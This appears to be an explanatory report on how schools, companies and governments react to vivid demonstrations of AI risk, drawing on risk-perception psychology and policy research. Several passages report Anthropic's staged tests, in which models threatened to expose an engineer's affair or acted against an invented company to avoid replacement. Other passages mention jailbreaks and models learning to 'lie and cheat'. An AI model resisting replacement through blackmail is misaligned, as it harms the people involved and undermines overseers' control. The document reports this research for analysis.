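# How institutions react to vivid demonstrations of AI risk

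## What is a vivid demonstration of AI risk, and how can an institution respond?

A vivid demonstration of AI risk is an easily pictured event or test in which an AI system fails or does something dangerous. Companies, schools and governments sometimes rewrite their AI rules soon after one, and some later reverse the changes. In April 2023 Samsung Electronics restricted chatbots in its phone and appliance division after an engineer uploaded internal source code to OpenAI's ChatGPT, as Kim reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (2023). Three years later it opened ChatGPT to all of that division's employees, according to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 but had changed their minds by May, when their chancellor, David Banks, promised in *ChatGPT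 caught NYC schools off guard* to help staff and students explore it.

### Five kinds of demonstration

The events that set off such rules fall into five kinds:

- an accident inside the institution, such as the Samsung engineer's upload;
- a public surprise about what a tool can do, such as ChatGPT writing a competent school essay on request;
- a researcher's finding, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards are meant to block);
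- a staged test, which researchers set up in an artificial setting, such as the one in which a model from the AI company Anthropic threatened to expose an engineer's affair;
- a reported harm to a person, such as parents' account of a companion chatbot, a program built to act as a friend or confidant, that encouraged their child's self-harm.

An accident inside the institution is the most direct evidence because it involves the institution's own staff, data and tools. But it is a single event, and people may disagree about its cause. Amazon's retail website went down several times in one week of March 2026. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents attributed a "trend of incidents" to changes that engineers had made with AI help. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

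A public surprise doesn't require a failure. ChatGPT worked as OpenAI had intended, and teachers saw the danger in its effect on their own work. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that some feared their writing assignments would soon be obsolete.

Researchers often study a different system from the one an institution runs, or the same system in different circumstances. When New York City announced new limits on classroom AI in September 2026, Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon defended them by citing a report on OpenAI's models by METR, an independent evaluator. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), she said that models were learning to "lie and cheat". The report may be a good reason for caution about AI in general, but it is much weaker evidence about a reading tutor, which may run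 on another model and can take far fewer actions.

The blackmail test has the same limit. Anthropic gave its model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in invented corporate settings. Models from every developer acted against the invented company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. These results show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary office, because the scenarios left the models no other option.

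Institutions usually hear about harm to a person from a lawsuit or a newspaper, while the cause is disputed. Such a report can still be the only early sign of a rare, severe danger.

Institutions sometimes restrict AI without a demonstration prompting them. JPMorgan Chase curbed its staff's use of ChatGPT in 2023, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that no specific incident had triggered the move, which reflected the bank's normal controls on outside software. So an alarming story from the same month as a ban did not necessarily cause it.

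### The ladder of responses

In *Public health* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranked the options open to a public health authority on an "intervention ladder", from doing nothing at the bottom to removing choice altogether at the top. It held that a measure should be proportionate to its intended effect and that more intrusive measures need stronger justification. Where robust evidence is missing, the council wanted the measure to come with a programme to gather it.

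Five levels of response are enough for AI rules. An institution that takes no action leaves its rules unchanged, though it may keep monitoring. In January 2023, for example, Chicago's schools had not blocked ChatGPT but were reviewing it, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. A warning tells people about the risk but leaves the tool available. Amazon cautioned employees that same month against giving chatbots confidential information, as Gordon reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023).

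Conditional use permits the tool but limits who may use it, with what data, for what purpose, or with whose approval. This category covers the widest range of responses. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2023), a study of policies at the top 100 US universities, quotes guidance from the University of California, Irvine, telling individual faculty to decide for their own courses. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the head of a tech recruiting company who forbade AI-written internal messages. Despite her strict wording, this was also conditional use, because the rule covered only one use of AI.

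A moratorium is a ban with a stated end date or review date. According to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York's 2026 rule keeps student-facing generative AI out of classrooms through eighth grade for one school year, and an advisory coalition will deliver recommendations in April 2027. A blanket ban forbids a tool or class of tools for nearly all users and purposes in an institution. Kim listed two Korean examples from 2023, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the steelmaker POSCO, which had barred employees from using generative AI chatbots at work.

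The top two rungs can be hard to tell apart. Samsung told staff that it was "temporarily restricting" generative AI until it had prepared security measures, and Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 pending an assessment of risks and benefits. Both measures were presented as temporary, but neither was a moratorium because neither set a date for its end or review.

The bioethicist Angus Dawson argued in *Snakes and ladders* that Nuffield's ladder is a poor model for policy decisions and likely to produce bad ones. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) argues more specifically that the council treated every intervention as a loss of autonomy, when some interventions increase it. This objection also applies to schools. Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended New York's moratorium by saying that children need to wrestle with hard problems on their own. If he is right, the stricter rule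 leaves pupils better able to think for themselves. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein (2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*) that better-off families would give their children the technology anyway and poor children would suffer.

A higher rung is therefore a stricter rule, but not necessarily a worse one. Scope and duration vary separately from strictness, so a total ban on one tool in one department for one month may constrain people less than a permanent approval requirement across a whole company.

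### Headlines and rules

Many of the "bans" in the news were less strict than their headlines implied. CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT* covered the same restriction that Bloomberg had called a curb. Samsung's ban applied to one division, while its chip division only limited chatbot use. In 2023, New York's schools put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube and Netflix, but any school could request access, which makes the rule conditional use. The block did not cover pupils' own phones or home connections.

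The pattern continued in 2026. The Associated Press's *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* described a one-year moratorium that exempted assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools for multilingual learners. Teachers could still use AI to plan lessons. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune that they did not.

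Headlines also miss bans. Baltimore County's schools told Chalkbeat that they had made no policy on ChatGPT but had blocked the site on student devices earlier in the school year. The text of a rule (whom it covers, on which devices, until when, with what exceptions) is a better guide to its rung than the verb in a news story.

### When is a response out of proportion?

A calibrated response is a rule whose scope, strictness and duration match the size and likelihood of the risk and the burden of the rule. It can be as mild as a reminder or as strict as a ban. After a leak of source code, a ban within days can be calibrated and a reminder can be too weak, because nobody can reliably recall code from another company's servers and a few weeks without a chatbot may do a firm little harm. State Senator Jabari Brisport made a similar argument for New York's moratorium, saying that officials "took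 too long" to respond to social media and smartphones.

A reversal happens when the body that imposed a ban formally lifts or replaces it, so a ban that staff stop obeying has not been reversed. Backlash is organised opposition to a policy, and it can come from either side. Klein described a wave of anti-technology backlash behind the new limits on AI in American schools. When New York acted, the parents' group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces complained that the city had not gone far enough. One expert's criticism in a newspaper does not amount to backlash, and neither criticism nor backlash shows by itself that a rule was wrong.

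Any of these would be evidence that a response was disproportionate: the institution lifted the rule early although the risk had not changed, people widely evaded the rule, or the rule cost more than the harm it avoided.

Early lifting is the easiest of these to observe, but it proves little on its own because the tool may have become safer. When Samsung imposed its ban in 2023, OpenAI could train its models on what users typed into ChatGPT. Gordon reported that OpenAI had announced an opt-out only the week before, along with automatic exclusion for business subscribers. The version Samsung adopted in 2026 came with data protection and controls over who could use it, so the ban and the later rollout could both have been right. An institution may also have trained its staff or built its own safeguards during the ban, which would make the pause useful even if the tool did not change.

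New York's first reversal is more informative because it came within months and Banks named no improvement in ChatGPT as a reason for it. He credited talks with technology companies and with teachers who were already using AI in class. In the same essay, he wrote that "initial caution was justified" and blamed "knee-jerk fear" for overlooking what the tool could offer. These judgements are compatible, because an institution can learn that it overestimated a risk even if its response was reasonable given what it knew at the time. The original response was disproportionate only if it was unreasonable given that knowledge.

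People evade bans through shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work or school without the institution's permission or knowledge. If most people under a ban keep using the tools, the institution has the drawbacks of the rule but little protection. Showing that this happens requires evidence from people who were under a ban. *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024), from the network equipment company Cisco, found that 48% of respondents admitted entering non-public company information into generative AI tools. That survey covered organisations with and without bans, so the figure measures risky habits rather than disobedience.

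Whether a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks is the hardest question to settle. Lost working time and lost practice with a tool are at least partly measurable, but a leak that the ban prevented leaves no record. Someone who compares only the visible drawbacks and benefits will therefore tend to conclude that the ban was not worthwhile.

### The selection problem

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from famous institutions that acted dramatically. New York's first block drew over 1,000 news articles, by Banks's count. In the same month, Chalkbeat checked with other large districts and found that Los Angeles and Baltimore County were blocking ChatGPT and six others were not. Few people outside those six districts would have heard about their decisions.

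A list of famous cases will make bans followed by reversals look more common than they are, because a ban makes news when a well-known body imposes it, and a reversal makes news mainly when the ban did. Such lists leave out the small firm that told its staff in 2023 to keep client names out of chatbots and still does, and the institution that saw an alarming demonstration and reasonably ignored it. Famous cases can still show how a ban comes about and why it ends, but not what proportion of demonstrations lead to bans or what proportion of bans are reversed.

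Surveys are a partial remedy. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, drew on 607 responses from US school systems between January and March 2026. It found that 1% said their district banned AI, down from 3% in 2024. Another 49% said their approach depended on the use case, 30% embraced AI and 19% had not yet defined a position. However, the survey counts districts, not pupils, and New York's 2026 moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils in one district. The responses also predate that moratorium and the one Los Angeles announced the same day.

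Bans were far more common among companies than among American school districts, so Samsung's restriction in 2023 was much less unusual than a district's outright ban has been. In Cisco's survey of 2,600 privacy and security professionals, published in January 2024, 27% said their organisation had banned generative AI for the time being, and 63% reported limits on what data employees could enter. Cisco (2026) later reported a fall from 28% to 7% within a year, but its chart combines outright bans with limits on data entry, so the size of the fall in bans alone is unclear.

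## Why does one striking failure move people more than statistics do?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied reactions like the "knee-jerk fear" that Banks blamed for New York's first block on ChatGPT, and they offer two main explanations. Striking events are easy to remember, so people may overestimate how common they are. Some hazards also frighten people for reasons that have little to do with how often they cause harm, such as a lack of control over them. The first explanation is better known, but the evidence for it is weaker than textbooks tend to suggest.

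### Judging by what comes to mind

People rarely have statistics to hand when they judge how likely something is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often go by how easily examples come to mind instead, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when examples are easy to recall for some other reason, such as fame or drama.

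In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters. In another experiment, 99 people heard a list of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other, then judged whether it held more men or more women. Eighty wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

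The researchers could check the answers to these questions, but their claims about ordinary life were more speculative. They suggested that seeing an overturned car makes an accident seem more likely for a while, and that a single compelling story about how something might happen could make it seem probable and make other outcomes harder to imagine. An account of a model threatening to expose an engineer's affair is this kind of story.

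Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for the same effect in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), a study of beliefs about 41 causes of death. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people in the United States. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

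In a further experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, perhaps because they started from a middling number and adjusted too little. This error was unrelated to how dramatic the causes were. But compared with their estimates for other causes that were about equally common, their estimates were also too high for floods, tornadoes and homicide, and too low for asthma, diabetes and stroke.

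News coverage was an obvious possible explanation. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that over 184 days their local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death never appeared at all. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up with two newspapers from opposite coasts, which found a correlation of about 0.70 between the deaths that people estimated and the deaths that the papers reported. The correlation became stronger after correcting for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that the influence might run the other way, since editors also print what readers already worry about.

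Explaining the bias to people did not remove it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 participants how memory and publicity could mislead them and asked them to resist the bias, but they did no better than 22 who had received no warning. In a second attempt, participants tried to improve on earlier wrong answers. Those who had read about the bias improved 53.8% of the answers on average, against 52.4% for those who had not. So reminding a school board that newspapers exaggerate may do little good.

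The study became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic, but its best-known finding has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for comparable data and reanalysed the original figures alongside one German and one Swiss dataset. In all three, the media overreported dramatic causes of death and underreported undramatic ones, but people overestimated the dramatic causes only in the 1978 data. When the three datasets were combined, the evidence favoured no difference in how people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among friends, relatives and acquaintances much more closely than the news. Pachur concluded that people can discount examples from a source they don't consider a reliable guide to frequency.

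That result matters for AI because most people don't know anyone whose chatbot leaked source code. Without personal examples, they might rely on the news more than Pachur's participants did, which is plausible but untested. His analysis also covered only estimates of frequency, and he noted that the media may still shape how much people worry and what rules they want.

The availability heuristic, judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind, can lead to too little caution as well as too much. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein cite evidence that people buy far more earthquake insurance just after a quake, then gradually stop as the memory fades. They also cite the geographer Robert Kates's finding that people on flood plains could not imagine a flood larger than those they had recently seen. An institution that waits for a memorable accident may have the same trouble imagining a harm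 that has no precedent.

### Dread risk and signal value

People can know that a hazard rarely kills and still want strict rules for it. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews a decade of research on why. Slovic and his colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The other groups could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but they evidently meant more than deaths by "risk".

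Researchers had people give each hazard numerical ratings on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, whether its effects were delayed, and whether it could kill many people at once. This method is known as the psychometric paradigm. A larger version covered 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce most of them to two factors.

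Slovic called one of these factors dread risk. A hazard scores high on it if people see the hazard as uncontrollable, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and often fatal, and feel that those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest. The other factor, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Many chemical technologies scored high on it.

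Dread was the better predictor of what people wanted done. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. But these were average ratings for whole groups, which tend to correlate much more strongly than individuals' answers.

Slovic also explained why accidents with similar tolls can have very different consequences. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few people beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public understands railways and knows roughly how often trains crash. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause an uproar because people take it as a warning of worse to come, which Slovic called signal value. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody but led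 to stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power, at enormous cost to the industry. Hazards that scored high on both dread and the unknown had the most signal value. Reporters and interest groups can then increase the alarm, a process called social amplification of risk.

Reacting to a failure's signal value can be rational. Suppose an observer estimates a system's failure rate by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to its record, a standard rule for small samples. If a familiar system has failed 1,000 times in a million uses, the estimate is about 0.1%, and one more failure hardly changes it. If a new system has worked ten times without failing, the estimate is 1 in 12, or about 8%. A failure on the next use nearly doubles the estimate, to 2 in 13, or about 15%.

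This reasoning assumes that the failure turned up in ordinary use, so it does not apply to a jailbreak that a researcher found only after thousands of attempts.

### Strong feelings and small probabilities

Dread is partly a feeling, and people can rely on feelings instead of calculation when they judge risk. The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much one likes or dislikes it overall. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues published experiments in which people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits then judged its risks to be lower, although they had read nothing new about the risks. When people had to answer quickly, they had a stronger tendency to rate high-benefit technologies as low-risk and low-benefit ones as high-risk. If people judge AI the same way, one alarming incident may lower an executive's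 opinion of how useful a chatbot is, even when the incident has no bearing on that.

Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested whether student volunteers judged risks more by their feelings (the affect heuristic) or by the examples they could recall (the availability heuristic). Overall, the deaths students remembered from their own social circles best explained their answers. But feelings mattered more to their judgments of how risky a hazard seemed, or how much society should pay to prevent a death from it, than to their estimates of how many people it killed. This may explain how the public can be roughly right about the number of deaths and still demand rules that the number alone would not justify.

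In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more extreme effect, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and mostly ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10. People would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely, because the thought of any shock was unpleasant.

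Sunstein argued that public demands for regulation can follow the same pattern, which is a reason for officials to explain the real odds before giving in to those demands. But he did not think officials could ignore the fear. Fear is unpleasant in itself and changes behaviour, so reducing it counts as a benefit if explaining the odds doesn't work.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, dread of flying led many Americans to drive instead, although driving was more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths with those of earlier years and estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the twelve months after the attacks because of the switch.

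Other researchers agree that road deaths rose but disagree about the number and the cause. Garrick Blalock and colleagues put the increase at 327 deaths a month in late 2001. Jenny Su and colleagues found in 2009 that the rise was concentrated in the Northeast, near the New York attack, where more of the fatal crashes also involved alcohol or drugs. They thought stress had made people drive worse. In reply, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer showed in 2012 that deaths rose most in the states where driving had increased most, which included states with good highways as well as those near New York. The two explanations could both be true, and the estimated toll depends on what one assumes would have happened without the attacks. Whatever the toll, people who avoid a dreaded hazard may turn to something more dangerous.

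### How people generalise from AI failures

Most of this research predates modern AI, and only a little of it has been applied to AI. In a survey published in 2024 by Philipp Brauner and colleagues in Germany, 1,100 people rated 71 statements about what AI might do in future. Their ratings of risk and benefit accounted for almost all of the variation in how good or bad they thought each prospect was, while how likely they thought it was made no significant difference. That resembles probability neglect, although a person can sensibly call a prospect bad without thinking it probable. The survey did not ask about control or catastrophic potential, so it does not show where AI belongs on Slovic's map of dreaded and unknown hazards.

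Experiments have also tested what people infer from a single failure. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies in which a total of 3,724 participants read about a mistake in a public service. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. In one study, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done this and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that a different algorithm, or a different person, would make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

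The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The researchers called this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalize from one AI system's failure to other systems more than from one person's failure to other people. The gap also appeared in a sample chosen to match the US population (4.81 versus 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 versus 4.78). In the main studies, the gap ranged from about 0.32 to 0.65 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the usual conventions. In an additional study, about a police system for preventing child abuse, it was 0.99 standard deviations.

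Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans, so one bad algorithm seems to represent the rest. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as considerably more alike than human employees, and this difference accounted for most of the gap in predicted failures. People who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who did badly.

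The researchers also made the effect disappear in two ways. First, they told participants that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. The predicted failure rating for the second algorithm dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person. Second, they described an algorithm that only assisted a human, who made the final decision. That algorithm was rated 4.30, against 5.39 for one working alone. This may help explain why requiring human approval is such an attractive response to an AI failure. It reassures people, but the experiment did not measure whether it prevents errors.

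The ratings in these studies came from online participants who read short texts and had nothing at stake, and every failure was an unambiguous error. None of the main studies included a group that read about no failure, so they show a difference between algorithms and people but not how much either kind of failure raised expectations. Participants also generalised from human mistakes, since their ratings for another person were mostly above the midpoint of the scale.

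It is also unclear how often transference is an error. Longoni and colleagues pointed out that government agencies buy their systems from different contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. That was a fair point about benefit calculators, but many chatbots and AI agents run on a few companies' models, which are built by similar methods. Someone who had seen only one developer's model fail Anthropic's blackmail test would have been right to suspect the others.

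Transference also differs from blame. In their review of earlier work, Longoni and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. In other experiments they cite, people stopped relying on an algorithmic adviser more quickly after an error than on a human one. So people may blame an algorithm less than a person and still refuse to use it or similar algorithms.

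The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphael Raux, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, propose that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. A human who fails at an easy task probably can't do a harder one, but an AI system may do complicated work well and still fail at something a child could do. In laboratory experiments, people did judge AI by human difficulty, and so they read too much into its failures at easy tasks. They may then decline to use a system that would have served them well.

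People also read too much into an AI system's success at tasks that humans find difficult, though this error receives less attention. A vivid success, such as a top examination score, can therefore produce too much trust, just as a silly mistake can produce too little. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, users lost much more trust after those that looked unlike what a person might have said. An institution that judges its chatbot by its oddest reply is likely to trust it too little for the same reason.

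### One victim against many

A story about one person also tends to move people more than a number does, a pattern known as the identifiable victim effect. Researchers tested whether it applies to AI risks with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. The researchers wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. Participants read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

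Every story raised concern, including the statistical ones, but the stories with a single victim raised it significantly more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically explained the difference in concern. The researchers did not vary vividness on its own, so the evidence that it caused the extra concern is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only hypothetical one, and the others came from news reports.

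This suggests that vividness does not depend on whether the event happened, so a staged test or an imagined scenario might worry people as much as a real accident. But participants rated their concern on a questionnaire straight after reading, so the experiment does not show how long the added concern lasted or whether they would have supported a ban. They were also recruited from an online panel and were not the people who write AI policies.

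### Is dread a mistake?

Slovic argued that ordinary people often lack information about hazards but have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns expert assessments leave out. People can reasonably care whether they chose a risk, who benefits from it and whether it could harm everyone at once, and a count of deaths doesn't measure any of these.

According to Longoni and colleagues, an automated government system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud and seized millions of dollars from them. Even if human clerks would have made as many errors, residents who knew this might still prefer the clerks. Residents could not opt out of the automated system, might not be able to find out why it had accused them, and were exposed to a single fault that could affect thousands of people at once.

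But some of what is called dread is factual error. Someone who wants a ban because he believes leaks happen every week, when they happen once in five years, is mistaken, and so is someone who thinks one state's algorithm shows how every other state's behaves. One test is to ask whether the person would still want the rule after learning the figures. If he would, because he thinks the harm is unfair or can't be undone, then he and the expert disagree about values, and more statistics won't settle it. The electric shock experiment shows why this test is hard to apply. Its participants knew the exact odds, and it is hard to say whether they gave them so little weight because of their values or because of a passing emotion they would later disown.

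The case for strict rules after a single failure is strongest when the harm is both catastrophic and irreversible, because waiting for enough incidents to estimate a rate would mean letting them happen. The case is much weaker for a chatbot that gives pupils wrong answers, since a school can count the errors and correct them.

### From individuals to officials

Nearly all the participants in these studies were students, online volunteers or members of civic groups, and they answered alone. Officials who make AI rules have colleagues, lawyers and records to consult, and usually more than a few minutes to decide, so they might be less prone to these errors.

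The limited evidence on experts suggests that they are prone to similar errors. The technology workers in Longoni and colleagues' study generalised from algorithmic failures about as much as the general public did. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with several major causes left out. Most did not notice how much was missing, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Seven internationally known engineers were also asked to predict how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it.

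Those were errors of technical judgment, and in some cases people worried too little. Nobody in these experiments had to write a rule, defend it or live under it, so the results don't show what a school board or a company's management does after a frightening report. An official may also restrict a tool without being frightened of it, because parents, customers or voters are frightened.

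## How does alarm turn into an institution's rule?

Most officials who restrict an AI tool have never seen it fail. They learn of the failure from a news story, a parent's call or a security team's memo, after several other people have decided which details to pass on. Researchers in psychology, law and political science have each described part of how such an event leads to a rule. Their accounts fit together fairly well, though some rest on much better evidence than others.

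### From an event to a signal

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues asked why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense. They borrowed a model from communications theory, in which a message passes through a series of transmitters that each strengthen some parts, weaken others and add new ones. In society, the transmitters are scientists, reporters, activists, public agencies and circles of friends. Concern tends to grow when the information is plentiful, disputed publicly by experts, dramatic, or phrased in words with ugly associations.

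In a small example from 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, published a blog post stating that fraud with deepfakes (fake images, voices or videos made with AI) was now "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian presented this informal judgement in a headline as a study's finding that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a warning to its own field.

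The responses of people and institutions can then spread the effects from the company or agency responsible to a whole industry. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first. But worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25%. Kasperson and colleagues noted that such indirect effects often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether people trust the institutions in charge, can blame someone and think the process is fair.

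An institution's response can add to the danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

Kasperson and colleagues held that no "true" risk exists apart from how people experience it, and that public alarm can correct technical assessments that leave out lost trust or unfairness. By "amplification," then, they did not mean exaggeration. Their framework is useful for deciding where to look, but it can't show that an institution overreacted, because it has no correct level of concern to compare with.

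In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested part of the framework with 154 volunteers, mostly in their early twenties. The first person in each of 14 chains read a balanced set of articles and wrote a message for the next person, who wrote one for the person after that, and so on through eight positions. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, a dreaded topic, and seven with food additives. The messages about nuclear energy grew more negative as they were passed along. The messages about additives showed no significant trend, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two trends differed.

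Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position, and on one branch the sixth person also received the original articles. Those people distorted fewer statements than the sixth people on the other branch (20% against 61%). But their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than the messages on the other branch. A school board that reads the full technical report only after a month of second-hand accounts may be affected in the same way.

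### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a self-reinforcing process in which people express a belief, and others hear it more often, find it more plausible, and repeat it themselves. Some go along because they know little and assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and the people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

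One example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, on the site of a former chemical dump. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers reported residents' fears. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency found that the contamination was not a threat, but that summer a resident named Lois Gibbs began going door to door to organise protests. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed temporarily moving pregnant women and children under two. Residents took this limited precaution as an admission of danger, and Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt those two groups.

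Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. In 1980 someone leaked an unreviewed study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. President Jimmy Carter then ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Scientists later rejected the chromosome study.

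Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as a costly mistake, citing follow-up studies that found no abnormal pattern of illness. But in 2011, New York State researchers reported that babies born at Love Canal before the evacuation had been premature more often than expected. Kuran and Sunstein chose the case because the alarm spread, so it illustrates their theory but does not test it. They did not think cascades were always harmful, and their examples include the struggle for black civil rights.

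The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the informational half of the theory in 1997. Each participant privately drew a ball from an urn, then publicly guessed which of two urns it had come from. Once the early guesses leaned one way, later participants usually followed, even when their own ball suggested the other urn. This was often sensible, because several earlier guesses carried more information than one ball. But it means the tenth person to agree may have added no evidence. The experiment did not cover fear of disapproval, which is probably the more important motive when a parent speaks at a public meeting.

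### Getting onto the agenda

Public concern produces a rule only if someone with authority takes it up. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the policy agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events changed the dominant issues in their policy area and could lead interest groups to mobilise, either to expand the issue or to contain it.

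Birkland's evidence included testimony to Congress about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, he coded each speaker by qualities such as affiliation and tone. He also built a model that explained attention by news coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilised, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland's explanation, in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that there is more "politics" in earthquakes. The attention an event received depended on who was already organised to use it, as well as on the destruction.

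A school in Westfield, New Jersey, became the centre of a similar campaign in 2023, after reports that students had circulated AI-made nude images of female classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces what happened next. One parent wrote to the others, urging them to demand a better response. Parents held meetings, the school promised to educate students, the police opened an investigation and the local council publicly acknowledged the matter. British newspapers then picked up the story. The police had not recovered any of the images, although some students and staff reportedly saw them in private chats. The alarm may well have been justified, but it did not depend on the strength of the evidence.

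### Why the first rule is often a ban

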